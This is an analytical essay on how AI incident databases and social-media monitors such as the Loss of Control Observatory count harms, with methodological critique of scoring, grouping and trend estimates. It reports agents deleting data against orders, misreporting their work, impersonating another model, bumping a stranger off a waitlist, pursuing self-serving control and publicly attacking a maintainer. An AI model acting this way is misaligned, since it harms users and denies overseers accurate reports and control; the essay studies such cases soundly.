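MIT's domain taxonomy has a subdomain for inequality and declining job quality, but this would only partly solve the problem. The models in MIT's pilot had to choose one domain per incident, so Amazon's recruiting tool would probably go under discrimination, and someone who looked only at the employment subdomain would miss it. MIT has suggested that a model could instead score how relevant every label is to an incident. RiskNet already allows several domains per incident, but its F1 for subdomains is low, so many of the finer labels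 will be wrong or missing.

Gradual job losses are harder still to record. The MIT AI Risk Initiative notes that its severity scale rates individual incidents, so it doesn't capture harms that build up over many events, such as labour displacement. The OECD has labelled a story about AI's effects on jobs and inequality as a hazard because it reported no harm that had already happened. If companies replace 10,000 workers a few at a time, there may never be an event to label, so employment statistics would be a better source.

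## Detecting incidents in posts by AI users

Some harms happen as separate events but rarely make the news because they are too small or too technical, such as a coding agent deleting a programmer's folder. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) describes another example, in which an Australian gym member was using OpenClaw, an AI agent (a program that takes actions on a user's behalf, such as sending messages or running code). Apparently without its user's knowledge, the agent removed another member from the waiting list for a popular class so that its user got a place. It later apologised but couldn't put the other person back.

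People post about such cases online, often with a screenshot. The Loss of Control Observatory looks for these posts on X. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs it with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Tommy Shaffer Shane, Simon Mylius and Hamish Hobbs describe the method in *Scheming in the wild*. They argue that journalists favour stories that are novel, emotive or involve a death, and that reports can take months to reach a database. AIID had only a small fraction of the incidents they found. AIM picked up the news coverage of their study in March 2026, but it grouped nearly 700 cases into a single entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (OECD, 2026).

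### What the observatory counts

The researchers define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. An AI system is misaligned if its goals differ from the intentions or interests of its developers or deployers. It is covert if it conceals its activities, objectives or abilities from the people overseeing it. In one example, a user asked an agent running on the Chinese model Kimi to start Claude Opus. The agent failed to do so, then pretended to be Opus for seven hours before revealing that it was not.

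The observatory also collects "scheming-related" behaviour, which is similar to scheming, may be a precursor to it, or could help researchers understand it. Behaviour can qualify by being either misaligned or covert. For example, an OpenClaw agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while ignoring its user's orders to stop, which counts even if the agent hid nothing. The LLM that scores the posts rates misalignment and covertness separately, but the researchers don't report how many incidents involved both, so their total can't be treated as a count of scheming in the full sense.

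An incident here doesn't need to involve harm either. For example, OpenAI's Codex wrote a file to disk while in a read-only mode, which the OECD would probably class as a hazard at most. Most of the harms were minor or easy to reverse. In two of the exceptions, Claude Code deleted a live system that held two and a half years of students' work, and another agent sent about $270,000 in cryptocurrency to a stranger who had asked for far less. The researchers acknowledge that incompetence may explain the more severe cases better than scheming does.

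### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The table shows how many posts were left after each stage, for 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.

| Stage | Number left | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 3,391,950 posts | – |
| Screening by a cheap LLM | 183,420 posts | 5.4% |
| Score of at least 5 out of 9 from a stronger LLM | 895 posts | 0.5% |
| Grouping of posts about the same event | 698 incidents | 78% |

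To pass the keyword search, a post must mention AI and include either a term linked to scheming, such as "rogue" or "without permission", or an expression of shock or fear. It must also have an image or a link to a shared chat. The search terms are in English, so the observatory presumably misses most posts in other languages.

The cheap LLM then rates each post's relevance as none, low, medium or high. The researchers instruct it to favour recall: "When in doubt, rate it higher." They describe the 183,420 remaining posts using the definition of "high", so only posts with that rating seem to go further. If so, the screening drops posts that describe a specific worrying behaviour but give little evidence or context. The researchers don't report recall for the search or the screening, so the number of genuine cases lost in these two stages is unknown.

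In the third stage, Claude Opus 4.6 reads each post and its images and scores the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 1 is for an obvious error or a case where the user tricked the AI into misbehaving. A 3 is for ambiguous behaviour that could easily be a mistake. A 5 requires clear evidence of behaviour that looks misaligned or covert, and ordinary explanations must be less plausible. The evidence may still be partial, the behaviour minor or the source doubtful. A 7 is for a case that would concern a sceptical expert.

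Finally, software groups posts about the same event. It first groups posts whose LLM summaries have similar wording. It then merges groups that mention the same product and the same kind of action, such as Claude deleting data, if the posts fall within 60 days of each other and the wording is at least slightly similar. This produced 690 groups. The researchers reviewed every group of three or more posts, apparently with help from Claude Opus 4.6, and ended up with 698 groups. The largest had 112 posts, all about the OpenClaw agent that deleted the emails. Without grouping, this one case would have made up an eighth of the total.

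The review fixed some mistakes but seems to have introduced others. It correctly split six posts about Claude deleting data into six incidents, because they described different users on different dates. It also split five posts about the coding tool Replit into five incidents, but the researchers' notes describe one post as a round-up of several agents' mistakes, another as a later report of a database deletion already on the list, and a third as a follow-up to the deletion of a codebase. The five posts probably describe two Replit incidents. The database deletion also appears to be a well-known case from July 2025, three months before the collection began, so the observatory sometimes counts an old event as new when somebody posts about it again.

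Of the 698 incidents, 516 (74%) scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counted as an incident. A threshold of 6 would have left 182 incidents, and a threshold of 7 only 30. One incident scored 8, and none scored 9. In the incident that scored 8, an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Its owner later shared the agent's instructions, which included no request for anything like this.

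### How accurate is the scoring?

To test the scoring, two experts each rated 52 posts. They discussed any post where their scores differed by more than two points, then averaged their scores to get a consensus. Nine LLMs then rated the same posts three times each. The experts' agreement with each other, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 against the consensus and was also the most consistent model. Averaging its scores with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 didn't improve the result.

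Scoring the model against a consensus raises its score somewhat, as in MIT's pilot, and so does picking the best of nine models on the same 52 posts. Still, a kappa of 0.77 suggests that Opus can usually distinguish strong evidence from weak.

The test doesn't show how many of the 895 posts should have passed. The researchers chose the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour, so good evidence was far more common among them than among the 183,420 screened posts. If Opus wrongly gave a 5 or more to 0.2% of the unsuitable posts, there would be about 365 false alarms, or 41% of the 895. A test with 52 posts can't detect an error rate that low. Kappa also gives little weight to one-point differences, even though the difference between a 4 and a 5 decides whether a post passes.

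Two people could run a better test with little work by scoring 200 of the 895 posts, chosen at random. This would estimate the precision to within about six percentage points. They could also check whether Opus is as strict about posts on Anthropic's products as about posts on its competitors'. Many of the observatory's cases concern Claude, and one concerns Opus 4.6 itself, which twice told a user that it had saved files when it hadn't.

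### Are the posts genuine?

A post on X can mislead because the screenshot is fake, or because the user exaggerated, left out the instructions that led to the behaviour, or mistook an ordinary error for deception. The case may also come from a laboratory test. The observatory's main defence is its prompt, which instructs Opus to penalise jokes, adverts, role-play and deliberate attempts to make an AI misbehave. If a post could show either scheming or an ordinary error, Opus must assume an error, and if either of two scores could fit, it must choose the lower one. Opus also flags experiments so that the researchers can exclude them.

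These rules should remove many bad posts, but an LLM can't tell whether a plausible screenshot has been edited. Links to shared chats are better evidence because, according to the researchers, users can't doctor them, but a link may not show all the instructions the user gave the chatbot. The researchers suggest contacting the people who posted when a use of the data requires more certainty. Opus also doesn't always follow its rules. Posts without a transcript are supposed to score 0, but it accepted a post about an agent that published malicious software packages, even though the evidence was an email exchange.

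Confessions are another weak form of evidence. In one case, an agent recommended a design that would keep it in charge of other programs, then admitted to a "control bias" when its user confronted it. But a chatbot may agree with an accusation only because the user made it. The researchers also advise extra caution when the main evidence is a chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers, because this text doesn't always reflect what produced the answer. A deleted database is much stronger evidence of an incident, although it doesn't show that the agent meant to deceive anyone.

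The researchers compare their data to the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients report suspected side effects of medicines. The regulator can't be sure every report is right, but it can still learn from the reports as a whole. This is a fair defence of using posts to discover new kinds of behaviour, but a weaker one for using them to measure a trend, since reports of a side effect can increase after publicity even if the drug is no more dangerous.

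### Why did the count rise fivefold?

The observatory's best-known result is that incidents rose 4.9-fold between the first month and the last. The researchers compared this increase with growth in two larger groups of posts to check whether people were simply talking more about AI. Each period in the table is 32 days.

| Measure | 12 October to 12 November | 9 February to 12 March | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
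| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |
| Posts that passed screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |

A rise this large is unlikely to be due to chance. False alarms wouldn't explain it either if they stayed the same share of screened posts. For example, if 0.1% of screened posts were false alarms, there would be about 31 in the first month and 53 in the last. Removing them would leave 34 and 266 real incidents, an even steeper rise.

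Growth in posting does seem to explain part of the increase. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the daily counts and found that incidents grew by about 47% a month. When they controlled for the number of screened and negative posts, the daily growth coefficient fell from 0.013 to 0.008, which is about 27% a month. The middle of the first period and the middle of the last are about 120 days apart, so the controlled model implies growth of

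$$e^{0.008 \times 120} \approx 2.6$$

or 2.6-fold instead of nearly fivefold. A version of the model that allows for more day-to-day variation still found a significant trend, though the evidence was weaker (p = 0.006, compared with less than one in a billion).

The remaining rise could come from heavier use of coding agents. An agent that can delete files has more ways to disobey its user than a chatbot that only writes text, and several popular agents came out during these months, including OpenClaw in November. The two comparison groups cover posts about all kinds of AI, so they would barely register a boom in agents. In this invented example, one in 2,000 posts about chatbots and one in 20 posts about agents leads to an incident:

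| | First month | Last month |
|---|---|---|
| Posts about chatbots | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| Incidents with chatbots | 15 | 24 |
| Posts about agents | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Incidents with agents | 50 | 300 |
| All posts | 31,000 | 53,000 |
| All incidents | 65 | 324 |

Posts rise 1.7-fold and incidents fivefold, as in the real data, although neither kind of AI has become more likely to misbehave. If this is what happened, the extra incidents are real and users did lose files, but it would be wrong to conclude that AI systems had become more inclined to scheme.

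A change in who posts could have a similar effect. Posts with clearer evidence score higher, so a programmer's full screenshot of an agent's commands will score higher than a cropped picture of a chat. If more programmers started posting, or if users learned what convincing evidence looks like, more posts would reach a 5. The share of screened posts that became incidents rose from 0.2% to 0.6%, which fits this explanation as well as it fits worse behaviour by AI. Following a fixed set of accounts that posted about coding agents in both periods would be one way to separate the two explanations.

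Viral cases may also have contributed. The matplotlib story spread between 12 and 15 February, near the start of the last period. Grouping removes repeated posts about that story, but not posts from people who read it and then shared what their own agent had done in January. If this effect were large, the daily count should jump after a viral case and then fall back, and many of the new posts should describe older events. The researchers could check this with their existing data.

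The researchers don't claim to have ruled these explanations out. They write that the rise could reflect a greater propensity to scheme, but also wider deployment of agents, more extensive use, or changes in reporting. They say their method can't reliably track propensity over time, because that would require knowing how often a model could have schemed but didn't. They think the data can reveal spikes that deserve investigation. That seems right, though it is a much more modest use than readers might expect from the headline figure.

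### After March 2026

The observatory's later counts were less steady, at 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The observatory shared the July findings with the Guardian, and The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026) was among the reports that followed. AIM again recorded the news as a single entry, the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

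July's total was almost double June's, but its daily rate of 9.9 incidents was about the same as the 10.0 in the last period of the original study. The daily rate must have fallen by about half between March and June and then recovered. The observatory counted a record 338 incidents in the 30 days to 7 August, or 11.3 a day. The previous peak was 10.5 a day, in March. If the growth of 47% a month had continued, there would have been around 2,000 incidents in July.

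The count halved by June and doubled in July. New products, changes in how many people use agents and the attention of X users seem more likely to explain such quick changes than shifts in how prone AI systems are to misbehave. Changes to the observatory's own search or scoring could also have affected the count. Comparing only June and July suggests an alarming trend, but July's count is close to March's.

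By 9 August the observatory had identified 1,664 incidents. Eastern Eye gives the total for 2026 as more than 1,600, but IT之家 describes the 1,664 in its text only as a running total, so the figure may include cases from late 2025. Most of the year's cases came from software developers using AI at work, and most cases caused no significant harm. The observatory also reported that a growing share of cases was more severe, but it judged severity by the degree of deception or misalignment, not by the damage done.

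### Posts on Reddit

The observatory's researchers expect that Reddit, a site made up of thousands of discussion forums, contains many more cases. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, describe a similar system they built to search Reddit for any kind of harm from AI. They collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 forums between January 2025 and June 2026, and an LLM kept 575,000 of them. That total counts posts rather than incidents, and it includes posts about fears for the future if the writer expresses distress. But the posts reveal harms that would rarely make the news, such as grief after a company discontinues an AI companion.

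Two researchers checked 50 posts that the LLM had kept and 50 that it had rejected. They reported a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.97. At that precision, roughly 170,000 of the 575,000 posts the LLM kept aren't about harm from AI, though a later stage is meant to remove some of these. The recall figure is too high, because rejected posts made up half of the test but about 90% of the real collection. The reported figures imply that the LLM wrongly rejected one of the 50 posts. If it also wrongly rejected 2% of the other 5.1 million posts, it missed about 100,000 posts about harm from AI and found about 400,000, a recall of 80%. Because this estimate rests on a single mistake, the true recall could be from about 40% to 99%.

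The choice of forums could also distort trends. Rowe and colleagues selected the 1,000 forums with the highest share of posts about AI harms in May and June 2026, then collected their posts from January 2025 onwards. This selection includes forums where people had only recently started discussing AI harms but leaves out those where such discussion had declined, so the number of posts about harms in the sample would probably grow even if discussion across Reddit stayed the same. The researchers also point out that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated.

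### What users don't report

Records of whole working sessions avoid some of these problems, because they include the sessions in which nothing went wrong. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examined 20,574 real sessions with coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which the agent's behaviour departed from what the developer wanted. In 38% of the episodes, the agent broke a constraint the developer had set. In 23%, or about one episode for every six sessions, it misreported its own work, for example by claiming that a test had passed when it hadn't.

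Many of these episodes are probably ordinary errors that the observatory would score below 5. But the observatory found only 698 incidents in five months on the whole of X, so users seem to post only a tiny fraction of what goes wrong. Repeating the session study every few months, with the same kinds of users and tasks, would also be a much better test of whether agents are becoming less obedient.

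Users can only post about behaviour that they notice. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, keeps a list called *Documented AI Agent Incidents* that draws on other sources. Of its 44 incidents, 18 come from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents, mostly Anthropic's reports on its models, and 2 from companies that shared them anonymously. METR chose the incidents partly because they were interesting, so the list can't show how common such behaviour is. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on closer review, so the user might not have known to post about it. None of the 44 agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the logs, so a company that routinely checked its records could have caught them all. If agents get better at deceiving their users, the observatory's count could fall while scheming increases.

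## Which harms the news reports and which it misses

A harm enters a news-based database only if somebody notices it, recognises that AI was involved and tells a journalist, and an outlet the database covers publishes the story. The chance that all this happens is the reporting probability. It is probably close to 100% when a robotaxi kills a pedestrian in San Francisco, and close to zero when a chatbot gives someone slightly bad advice about a loan.

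### From a harm to a database entry

Mengesha and colleagues divide the path into six stages. The table applies them to two of their examples, with some invented details.

| Stage | Fatal robotaxi crash | Credit-scoring model that penalises some postcodes |
|---|---|---|
| Someone detects the harm | Bystanders see it | Each applicant sees only their own refusal |
| Someone attributes it to AI | The car has no driver | The bank's letter mentions only "your credit history" |
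| A record survives | Police report, video | The bank replaces the model and keeps no copy |
| Someone discloses it | Police, witnesses and lawyers | No applicant can afford to pursue it |
| The database picks up the report | Outlets worldwide cover it | A local paper might, in the local language |
| It fits the database's definition | Yes | Perhaps not, without a specific event |

If the stages are independent, the probabilities of passing them multiply. A harm with a 90% chance of passing each stage has a 53% chance of reaching the database, but one with a 50% chance at each stage has a 1.6% chance. A moderate disadvantage at every stage can therefore keep almost all harms of a given type out of the database.

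Some harms fall between these extremes. Mengesha and colleagues give the examples of algorithmic bias that victims challenge in court, harms that academic surveys uncover, and terrorism cases that governments keep quiet for security reasons. What happens after a harm also affects whether the news reports it. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which studies how organisations respond to AI incidents, notes that lawsuits, regulators' orders and settlements are more often public than other responses. If a company quietly fixes its software and apologises to the one customer who complained, journalists may have nothing to find.

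The gap between the harms that occur and those the news reports can be large for private conversations with chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that in about 4 million conversations in 2025, chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when American users sought support. For the same year, they found three individual cases in AIM and six in AIID. Their estimate combines OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent with estimates of the number of American chatbot users and the share of bad responses.

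The estimate is rough because it assumes that other chatbots resemble ChatGPT. Most of these conversations presumably didn't lead to an injury. But even if the estimate is 100 times too high, there were 40,000 such conversations, and each database has fewer than ten individual cases. Journalists usually learn about these conversations only when somebody dies and the family reads the chat logs.

For AIID, the fifth stage depends on a small group of people. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors supplied 84% of its 5,866 submissions. Most of them send in articles they happen to read, though some also use alerts and searches.

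Harms to workers can also be slow and diffuse. Ledford found that AIM's incidents involving workers were concentrated in the arts and entertainment, and he suspects that reliance on news overrepresents this sector. The Hollywood strikes, in which actors and writers demanded limits on AI, received heavy coverage regardless of how exposed the industry was. A call centre that gradually gives its staff less work is less likely to make the news, because it has no famous employees and no strike to report.

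### Differences between countries

Allaham and colleagues' six-country study gives some idea of how the choice of outlets affects which risks a monitor detects. They used GPT-4o to find articles describing an impact of AI, summarise the negative impacts, and assign each one to one of the seven domains in MIT's taxonomy. This produced 36,793 negative impacts from 12,385 articles. The researchers checked the summaries for 50 articles and were satisfied with 48. GPT-4o's domain labels had an average F1 of 0.90 on 300 impacts they labelled by hand.

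The table shows the percentage of each country's articles that covered the three most common domains, and how much of the sample came from a single outlet.

| Country | Articles | Socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious actors | Discrimination and toxicity | Largest outlet's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,983 | 37% | 31% | 20% | 10% (Forbes) |
| United Kingdom | 2,114 | 37% | 38% | 21% | 38% (The Guardian) |
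| India | 1,255 | 29% | 35% | 16% | 47% (Times of India) |
| Australia | 561 | 35% | 39% | 21% | 40% (Sydney Morning Herald) |
| Israel | 266 | 25% | 35% | 26% | 71% (Jerusalem Post) |
| South Africa | 206 | 45% | 33% | 24% | 72% (Daily Maverick) |

Human-computer interaction, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, was the least covered domain, appearing in 9% of all articles. The sample ends in October 2024, before most of the publicity about chatbots and suicide.

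Allaham and colleagues found statistically significant differences between countries in every domain except privacy and security. But with more than 12,000 articles, even small differences can be significant. They report the chi-square statistic, $\chi^2$, which grows with the size of the sample. Dividing it by the number of articles, $n$, gives a measure of how strong the relationship is, called Cramér's V:

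$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n}}$$

V ranges from 0, where country and coverage are unrelated, to 1, where the country fully determines whether an article covers the risk. Countries differ most in their coverage of socioeconomic and environmental risks, but even there V is only 0.07 ($\chi^2$ = 54.76). V is low partly because four-fifths of the articles come from American and British outlets, which cover these risks about equally often. The share of articles covering these risks still differs by 20 percentage points between South Africa and Israel.

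This gap may not be a difference between countries, because nearly three-quarters of the South African articles come from the Daily Maverick and a similar share of the Israeli ones come from the Jerusalem Post. The researchers suggest that social justice may carry particular weight in South Africa, but the interests of one publication's editors might explain the gap just as well. The test also treats each article as independent, even though articles from the same newsroom tend to reflect similar interests.

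### Differences between American outlets

Allaham and colleagues sorted the American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Coverage differed somewhat more between these groups than between countries. The largest difference was in coverage of discrimination and toxicity, with a $\chi^2$ of 116.52 for 7,983 articles, which gives a Cramér's V of 0.12.

Right-wing outlets covered this domain most, in 36% of their articles, compared with 25% for left-wing outlets. They also covered malicious actors most (43%, compared with 36% for left-wing outlets) and socioeconomic and environmental risks least (26%, compared with 37%). Centre-right outlets covered those risks most (40%).

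Stories with the same label often described very different complaints. Under discrimination, right-wing outlets wrote about Google's Gemini portraying America's founding fathers as people of colour, and about chatbots they considered biased against conservatives. Left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that discriminated against applicants of colour, and about police who wrongly arrested a woman eight months pregnant after a facial recognition match. Adding more conservative outlets to a monitor's feed would probably raise its count of discrimination stories, but few of the new stories would be about mortgages or arrests.

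These results also depend on a few publications. Right-wing outlets supplied only about 460 articles, and more than three-quarters of these came from Hot Air, NewsBusters and the Daily Caller.

All the articles are in English, so the Indian and South African samples leave out harms that only Hindi or Zulu media reported. Most of the articles are free to read, although several hundred come from The New York Times and The Washington Post. An "impact" can be a prediction, such as human extinction, so these percentages cover harms that outlets worry about as well as harms that have happened. They are a better guide to bias in AIM's hazards than in its incidents.

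### A few famous incidents and many obscure ones

Coverage is also very uneven between incidents. In the RiskNet data of Zhang and colleagues, 16,197 of the 54,386 incidents (29.8%) have a single report, and another 66.7% have 2 to 20. The remaining 3.5% or so have more than 20 each and must account for at least 15% of all reports. The most heavily covered incident has 151. Among heavily covered incidents, those with a given number of reports are about six times as common as those with twice that number.

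A monitor that counts incidents rather than articles gives a famous case no extra weight, but it can still miss incidents that get little coverage. RiskNet recorded 16,197 incidents with only one report each. If it had lost a random half of its articles, it would have lost about 8,000 of these incidents, but it would almost certainly have kept an incident with ten reports. Since so many incidents had exactly one report, many others probably had none. Some of the 16,197 actually had more than one report, though, because RiskNet's software sometimes splits one incident into several groups.

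Journalists' interests also change. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) grouped AIID's reports by topic. Robots and self-driving cars were prominent from 2015 to 2018. Coverage of robots then declined significantly, while biased algorithms in areas such as policing received more attention, as did generative AI from 2023. Robots probably continued to injure warehouse workers after 2018. The researchers attribute the decline in coverage to a shift in journalists' focus, because robot accidents affected relatively few people.

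News attention per fatal air accident rose between 1996 and 2017 even as accidents became less frequent, according to research by van der Meer and colleagues cited in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (Kolomiiets, 2026). AI might show the reverse, with each case getting less attention as harms become more common. For example, the first lawsuit over a chatbot and a suicide was international news, but the fiftieth may get a paragraph in a local paper.

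### Language and effort

Incidents in AIM are concentrated in the United States. *Examining the Nature and Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2026) analysed 3,494 entries collected in October 2024 and found that 48% were from the United States, 12% from China and 9% from the United Kingdom. Few came from Africa, South America or Central Asia. These percentages are a rough guide, because the study's yearly totals are inconsistent (it counts 2,206 incidents after November 2022 but only 1,090 for 2023 and 2024 together). The study attributes the concentration partly to AIM's English-language sources and to weaker reporting elsewhere. Some of it must also be real, because American companies and consumers adopted many AI products early.

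AIID provides more direct evidence because its editors have searched for cases they missed. In early 2026 Atherton searched news and fact-checking sites in the Balkans and south-eastern Europe. He found a fake 2023 video of the Croatian footballer Luka Modrić, three more Croatian cases from 2024, and three Bulgarian advertisements from 2024 for joint-pain remedies and other medical products. Local journalists or fact-checkers had documented these cases, but AIID didn't include them until someone searched in the right languages.

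This effort changed the overall counts. Scams and consumer fraud were the largest category among the 109 incidents that AIID added from February to April 2026, with 22. At least nine of the 22 came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria. Without those nine, the category would have had at most 13 incidents, fewer than the 16 for political misinformation. AIID's published roundups don't mention a similar search of Indonesian or Nigerian media, for example, so these counts don't show that the Balkans have an unusual problem with fake doctors.

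### Estimating what the databases miss

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many animals they have not seen, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how many cases of a disease their records miss. In principle, researchers could use it with just two incident databases to estimate how many AI incidents both miss.

Suppose database A has 200 incidents, database B has 150, and 50 are in both. A therefore contains 50 of B's 150 incidents, or one-third. If B's incidents are a fair sample of all incidents, A must contain about one-third of those too, so there are about 600 in total. In general,

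$$N \approx \frac{n_A \times n_B}{m}$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the sizes of the two databases and $m$ is the number of incidents they share. A and B together contain 300 different incidents (200 + 150 − 50), so the estimate implies that both missed another 300.

The method assumes that being in one database doesn't make an incident more likely to be in the other. This is false for AI incident databases. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes AIID and AIAAIC as drawing mainly on news and trade media, and Mengesha and colleagues think AIID and AIM probably share many sources.

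Suppose that 1,200 harms occurred, but the press reported only 600. A picks up a third of the reported harms and B a quarter, independently of each other. They then have 200 and 150 incidents with 50 in common, as before, and the estimate is again 600. This is a good estimate of how many harms the press reported, but it would be the same if the press had missed 10,000 harms instead of 600.

Differences in fame make the estimate lower still. In this invented example, the press reported 1,100 harms, of which 100 were famous:

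| | Harms reported | In A | In B | In both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 100 | 80 | 75 | 60 | 100 |
| Obscure | 1,000 | 120 | 75 | 9 | 1,000 |
| All | 1,100 | 200 | 150 | 69 | 435 |

The method gives the right answer when applied to each kind of harm separately, but it finds only 435 of the 1,100 when applied to all of them together. Both databases contain most of the famous cases, so they overlap heavily and each looks more complete than it is. Researchers could reduce this error by estimating incidents with many reports separately from those with few.

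Other errors raise the estimate. If software recognises only 40 of the 50 shared incidents in the first example, the estimate rises from 600 to 750. False entries also raise it, because they make a database larger without adding to the overlap. Specialisation raises it too, for example if AIID's editors concentrate on countries that AIM covers badly.

There seems to be no published capture-recapture estimate for AI incidents, or even a figure for how much the main databases overlap. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* combined 1,200 records from AIID, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from AIM, but did not remove incidents that appeared in more than one. Zhang and colleagues merged the duplicates between AIID and AIAAIC, checking them by hand, but don't report how many there were.

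Aviation has much better records, but researchers there have also been cautious about estimating how many events go unrecorded. Kolomiiets combined records from 128 sources into 279,485 accidents and other occurrences. More than one authority had recorded 10,757 of these. He declines to estimate how many events no authority recorded, because the global lists that could have served as an independent check are already part of his data.

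Measuring the overlap between AIID and AIM would still be useful. If researchers matched the incidents carefully and removed false entries, the overlap would give a rough minimum for the number of incidents that the press reported. To also estimate unreported harms, they would need a second list that doesn't depend on the news, such as hospital records, complaints to regulators or, for vehicles, mandatory crash reports. A good first step would be to check what share of the invented citations in AIM also appear in Charlotin's database of court decisions, after removing news stories that relied on that database.

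### Reports that overstate harm from AI

News can also add harms that didn't happen or that had little to do with AI. The AIID roundup describes the Balkan videos as "purportedly" AI-generated because editors usually can't verify how such videos were made. A scammer could also fake an endorsement by dubbing old footage. The qualifier "purportedly" is accurate, but it is lost when someone counts the incidents.

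Whether an incident involved AI is sometimes debatable. The same batch includes an Amazon van that got stuck on tidal mudflats in Essex after satellite navigation sent it along the Broomway, a notoriously dangerous path. Route-finding software may fit a broad definition of AI, but drivers were following bad directions long before AI incident databases existed. Companies may also have reasons to blame AI. For example, an employer that needs to cut jobs after a bad year may prefer to tell investors that AI has made the staff unnecessary.

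Repetition causes further overcounting. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 entries in AIM for 2025 that matched their question about chatbots and self-harm, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and stories that combined many cases. Press releases can also inflate the count. If a security company that sells fraud protection announces that AI fraud is soaring, and 50 websites reprint the announcement over several weeks, a monitor may record several incidents based only on the company's claim. Allaham and colleagues excluded press-release sites for a similar reason, but that doesn't remove newspaper articles based on press releases.

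Machine-written news is a newer problem. Ars Technica's article about the AI agent's attack on the matplotlib maintainer presented apparently AI-generated text as direct quotations from him. Ars Technica later retracted the article, and AIID now has one incident for the agent and another for the article. The maintainer could object to the quotations, but when a website uses an LLM to rewrite other outlets' stories, an error may spread to dozens of pages without anyone noticing. In AIM's vote among articles, ten copies of a mistaken story could outvote two accurate ones.

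Mengesha and colleagues argue that harms are so underreported that even a database that overcounts some incidents is probably a reasonable lower bound for most harms. This seems right for private or diffuse harms, such as bad advice from chatbots, but less so for rare and dramatic ones. Journalists probably report nearly every death involving a robotaxi, so there are few missing cases to offset the duplicates, and a raw count could easily be too high.

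### News as a check on companies

The companies that develop and deploy AI know more than journalists about how often their systems fail, but they have reasons not to publish what they know. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that when developers keep incident reports internal, outsiders can't analyse them or hold the developers accountable. Allaham and colleagues argue that journalists are structurally independent of these companies and can uncover effects that conflict with corporate goals. Their examples are journalists' investigations of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and of COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend.

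This independence has limits. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian note that news outlets can have conflicts of interest and must consider what their readers want. Journalists also can't count what happens in private, so they couldn't have produced the estimate of 4 million harmful conversations, which rests on figures that OpenAI chose to publish. But OpenAI also decided what counted as a bad response, and as of May 2026 Google had not released comparable figures for Gemini. News reports give outsiders something to compare company figures with. If a company reported that harmful responses had become rare while journalists kept finding new victims, a regulator would have good reason to ask for the underlying data.

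## Estimating trends from incident counts

AIM listed an average of 92 incidents and hazards a month in 2022 and 324 a month in 2025, according to the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026). The monthly average rose 3.5-fold, but incidents and hazards fell slightly as a share of all AI news. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, writes that reports in the AI Incident Database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and treats this as a sign of AI's growing potential for harm. But the counts could also have risen because people use AI more or because journalists write about it more.

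### AIM's count and its share of AI news

The OECD sorted AIM's entries into 14 themes, including synthetic media (such as deepfakes), child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It found that some themes gained share of the coverage, some lost it, and others rose and fell. A theme can lose share while its count rises. If privacy had made up 20% of entries in 2022 and 10% in 2025 (invented percentages), privacy entries would still have grown from about 18 a month to 32.

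The share of AI news that reports incidents is also hard to interpret. It corrects for the growth of AI journalism, but it doesn't measure how much people use AI. If harms tripled while news about AI companies' stock prices and products grew fivefold, this share would fall.

AIM's count has kept rising, from about 11 new entries a day in 2025 to a little under 30 now, which may be why the OECD's methodology page gives both 10 and 30 as the daily figure. The same page implies that AIM analysed about 1,000 AI events a day in both years. If so, the share of events that became entries would have risen from about 1% to almost 3%, but the OECD still says on AIM's front page that the share has fallen. Either the 1,000 figure or the front page is probably out of date.

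### Exposure, harm and reporting

A recorded count is the product of three things:

$$N = E \times h \times r$$

Here $E$ is exposure, $h$ is the number of harms per unit of exposure, and $r$ is the reporting probability. Suppose, for illustration, that exposure tripled between 2022 and 2025 and the reporting probability rose 1.5-fold. AIM's 3.5-fold rise would then mean that harms per unit of exposure fell by about a fifth, since 3.5/(3 × 1.5) = 0.78. The table shows how much the answer depends on these assumptions.

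| Exposure | Reporting probability | Harm per use | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times as high | 1.5 times as high | Down 22% | 2.3 times as high |
| 3 times as high | Unchanged | Up 17% | 3.5 times as high |
| 3 times as high | Half as high | Up 133% | 7 times as high |
| 7 times as high | Unchanged | Down 50% | 3.5 times as high |

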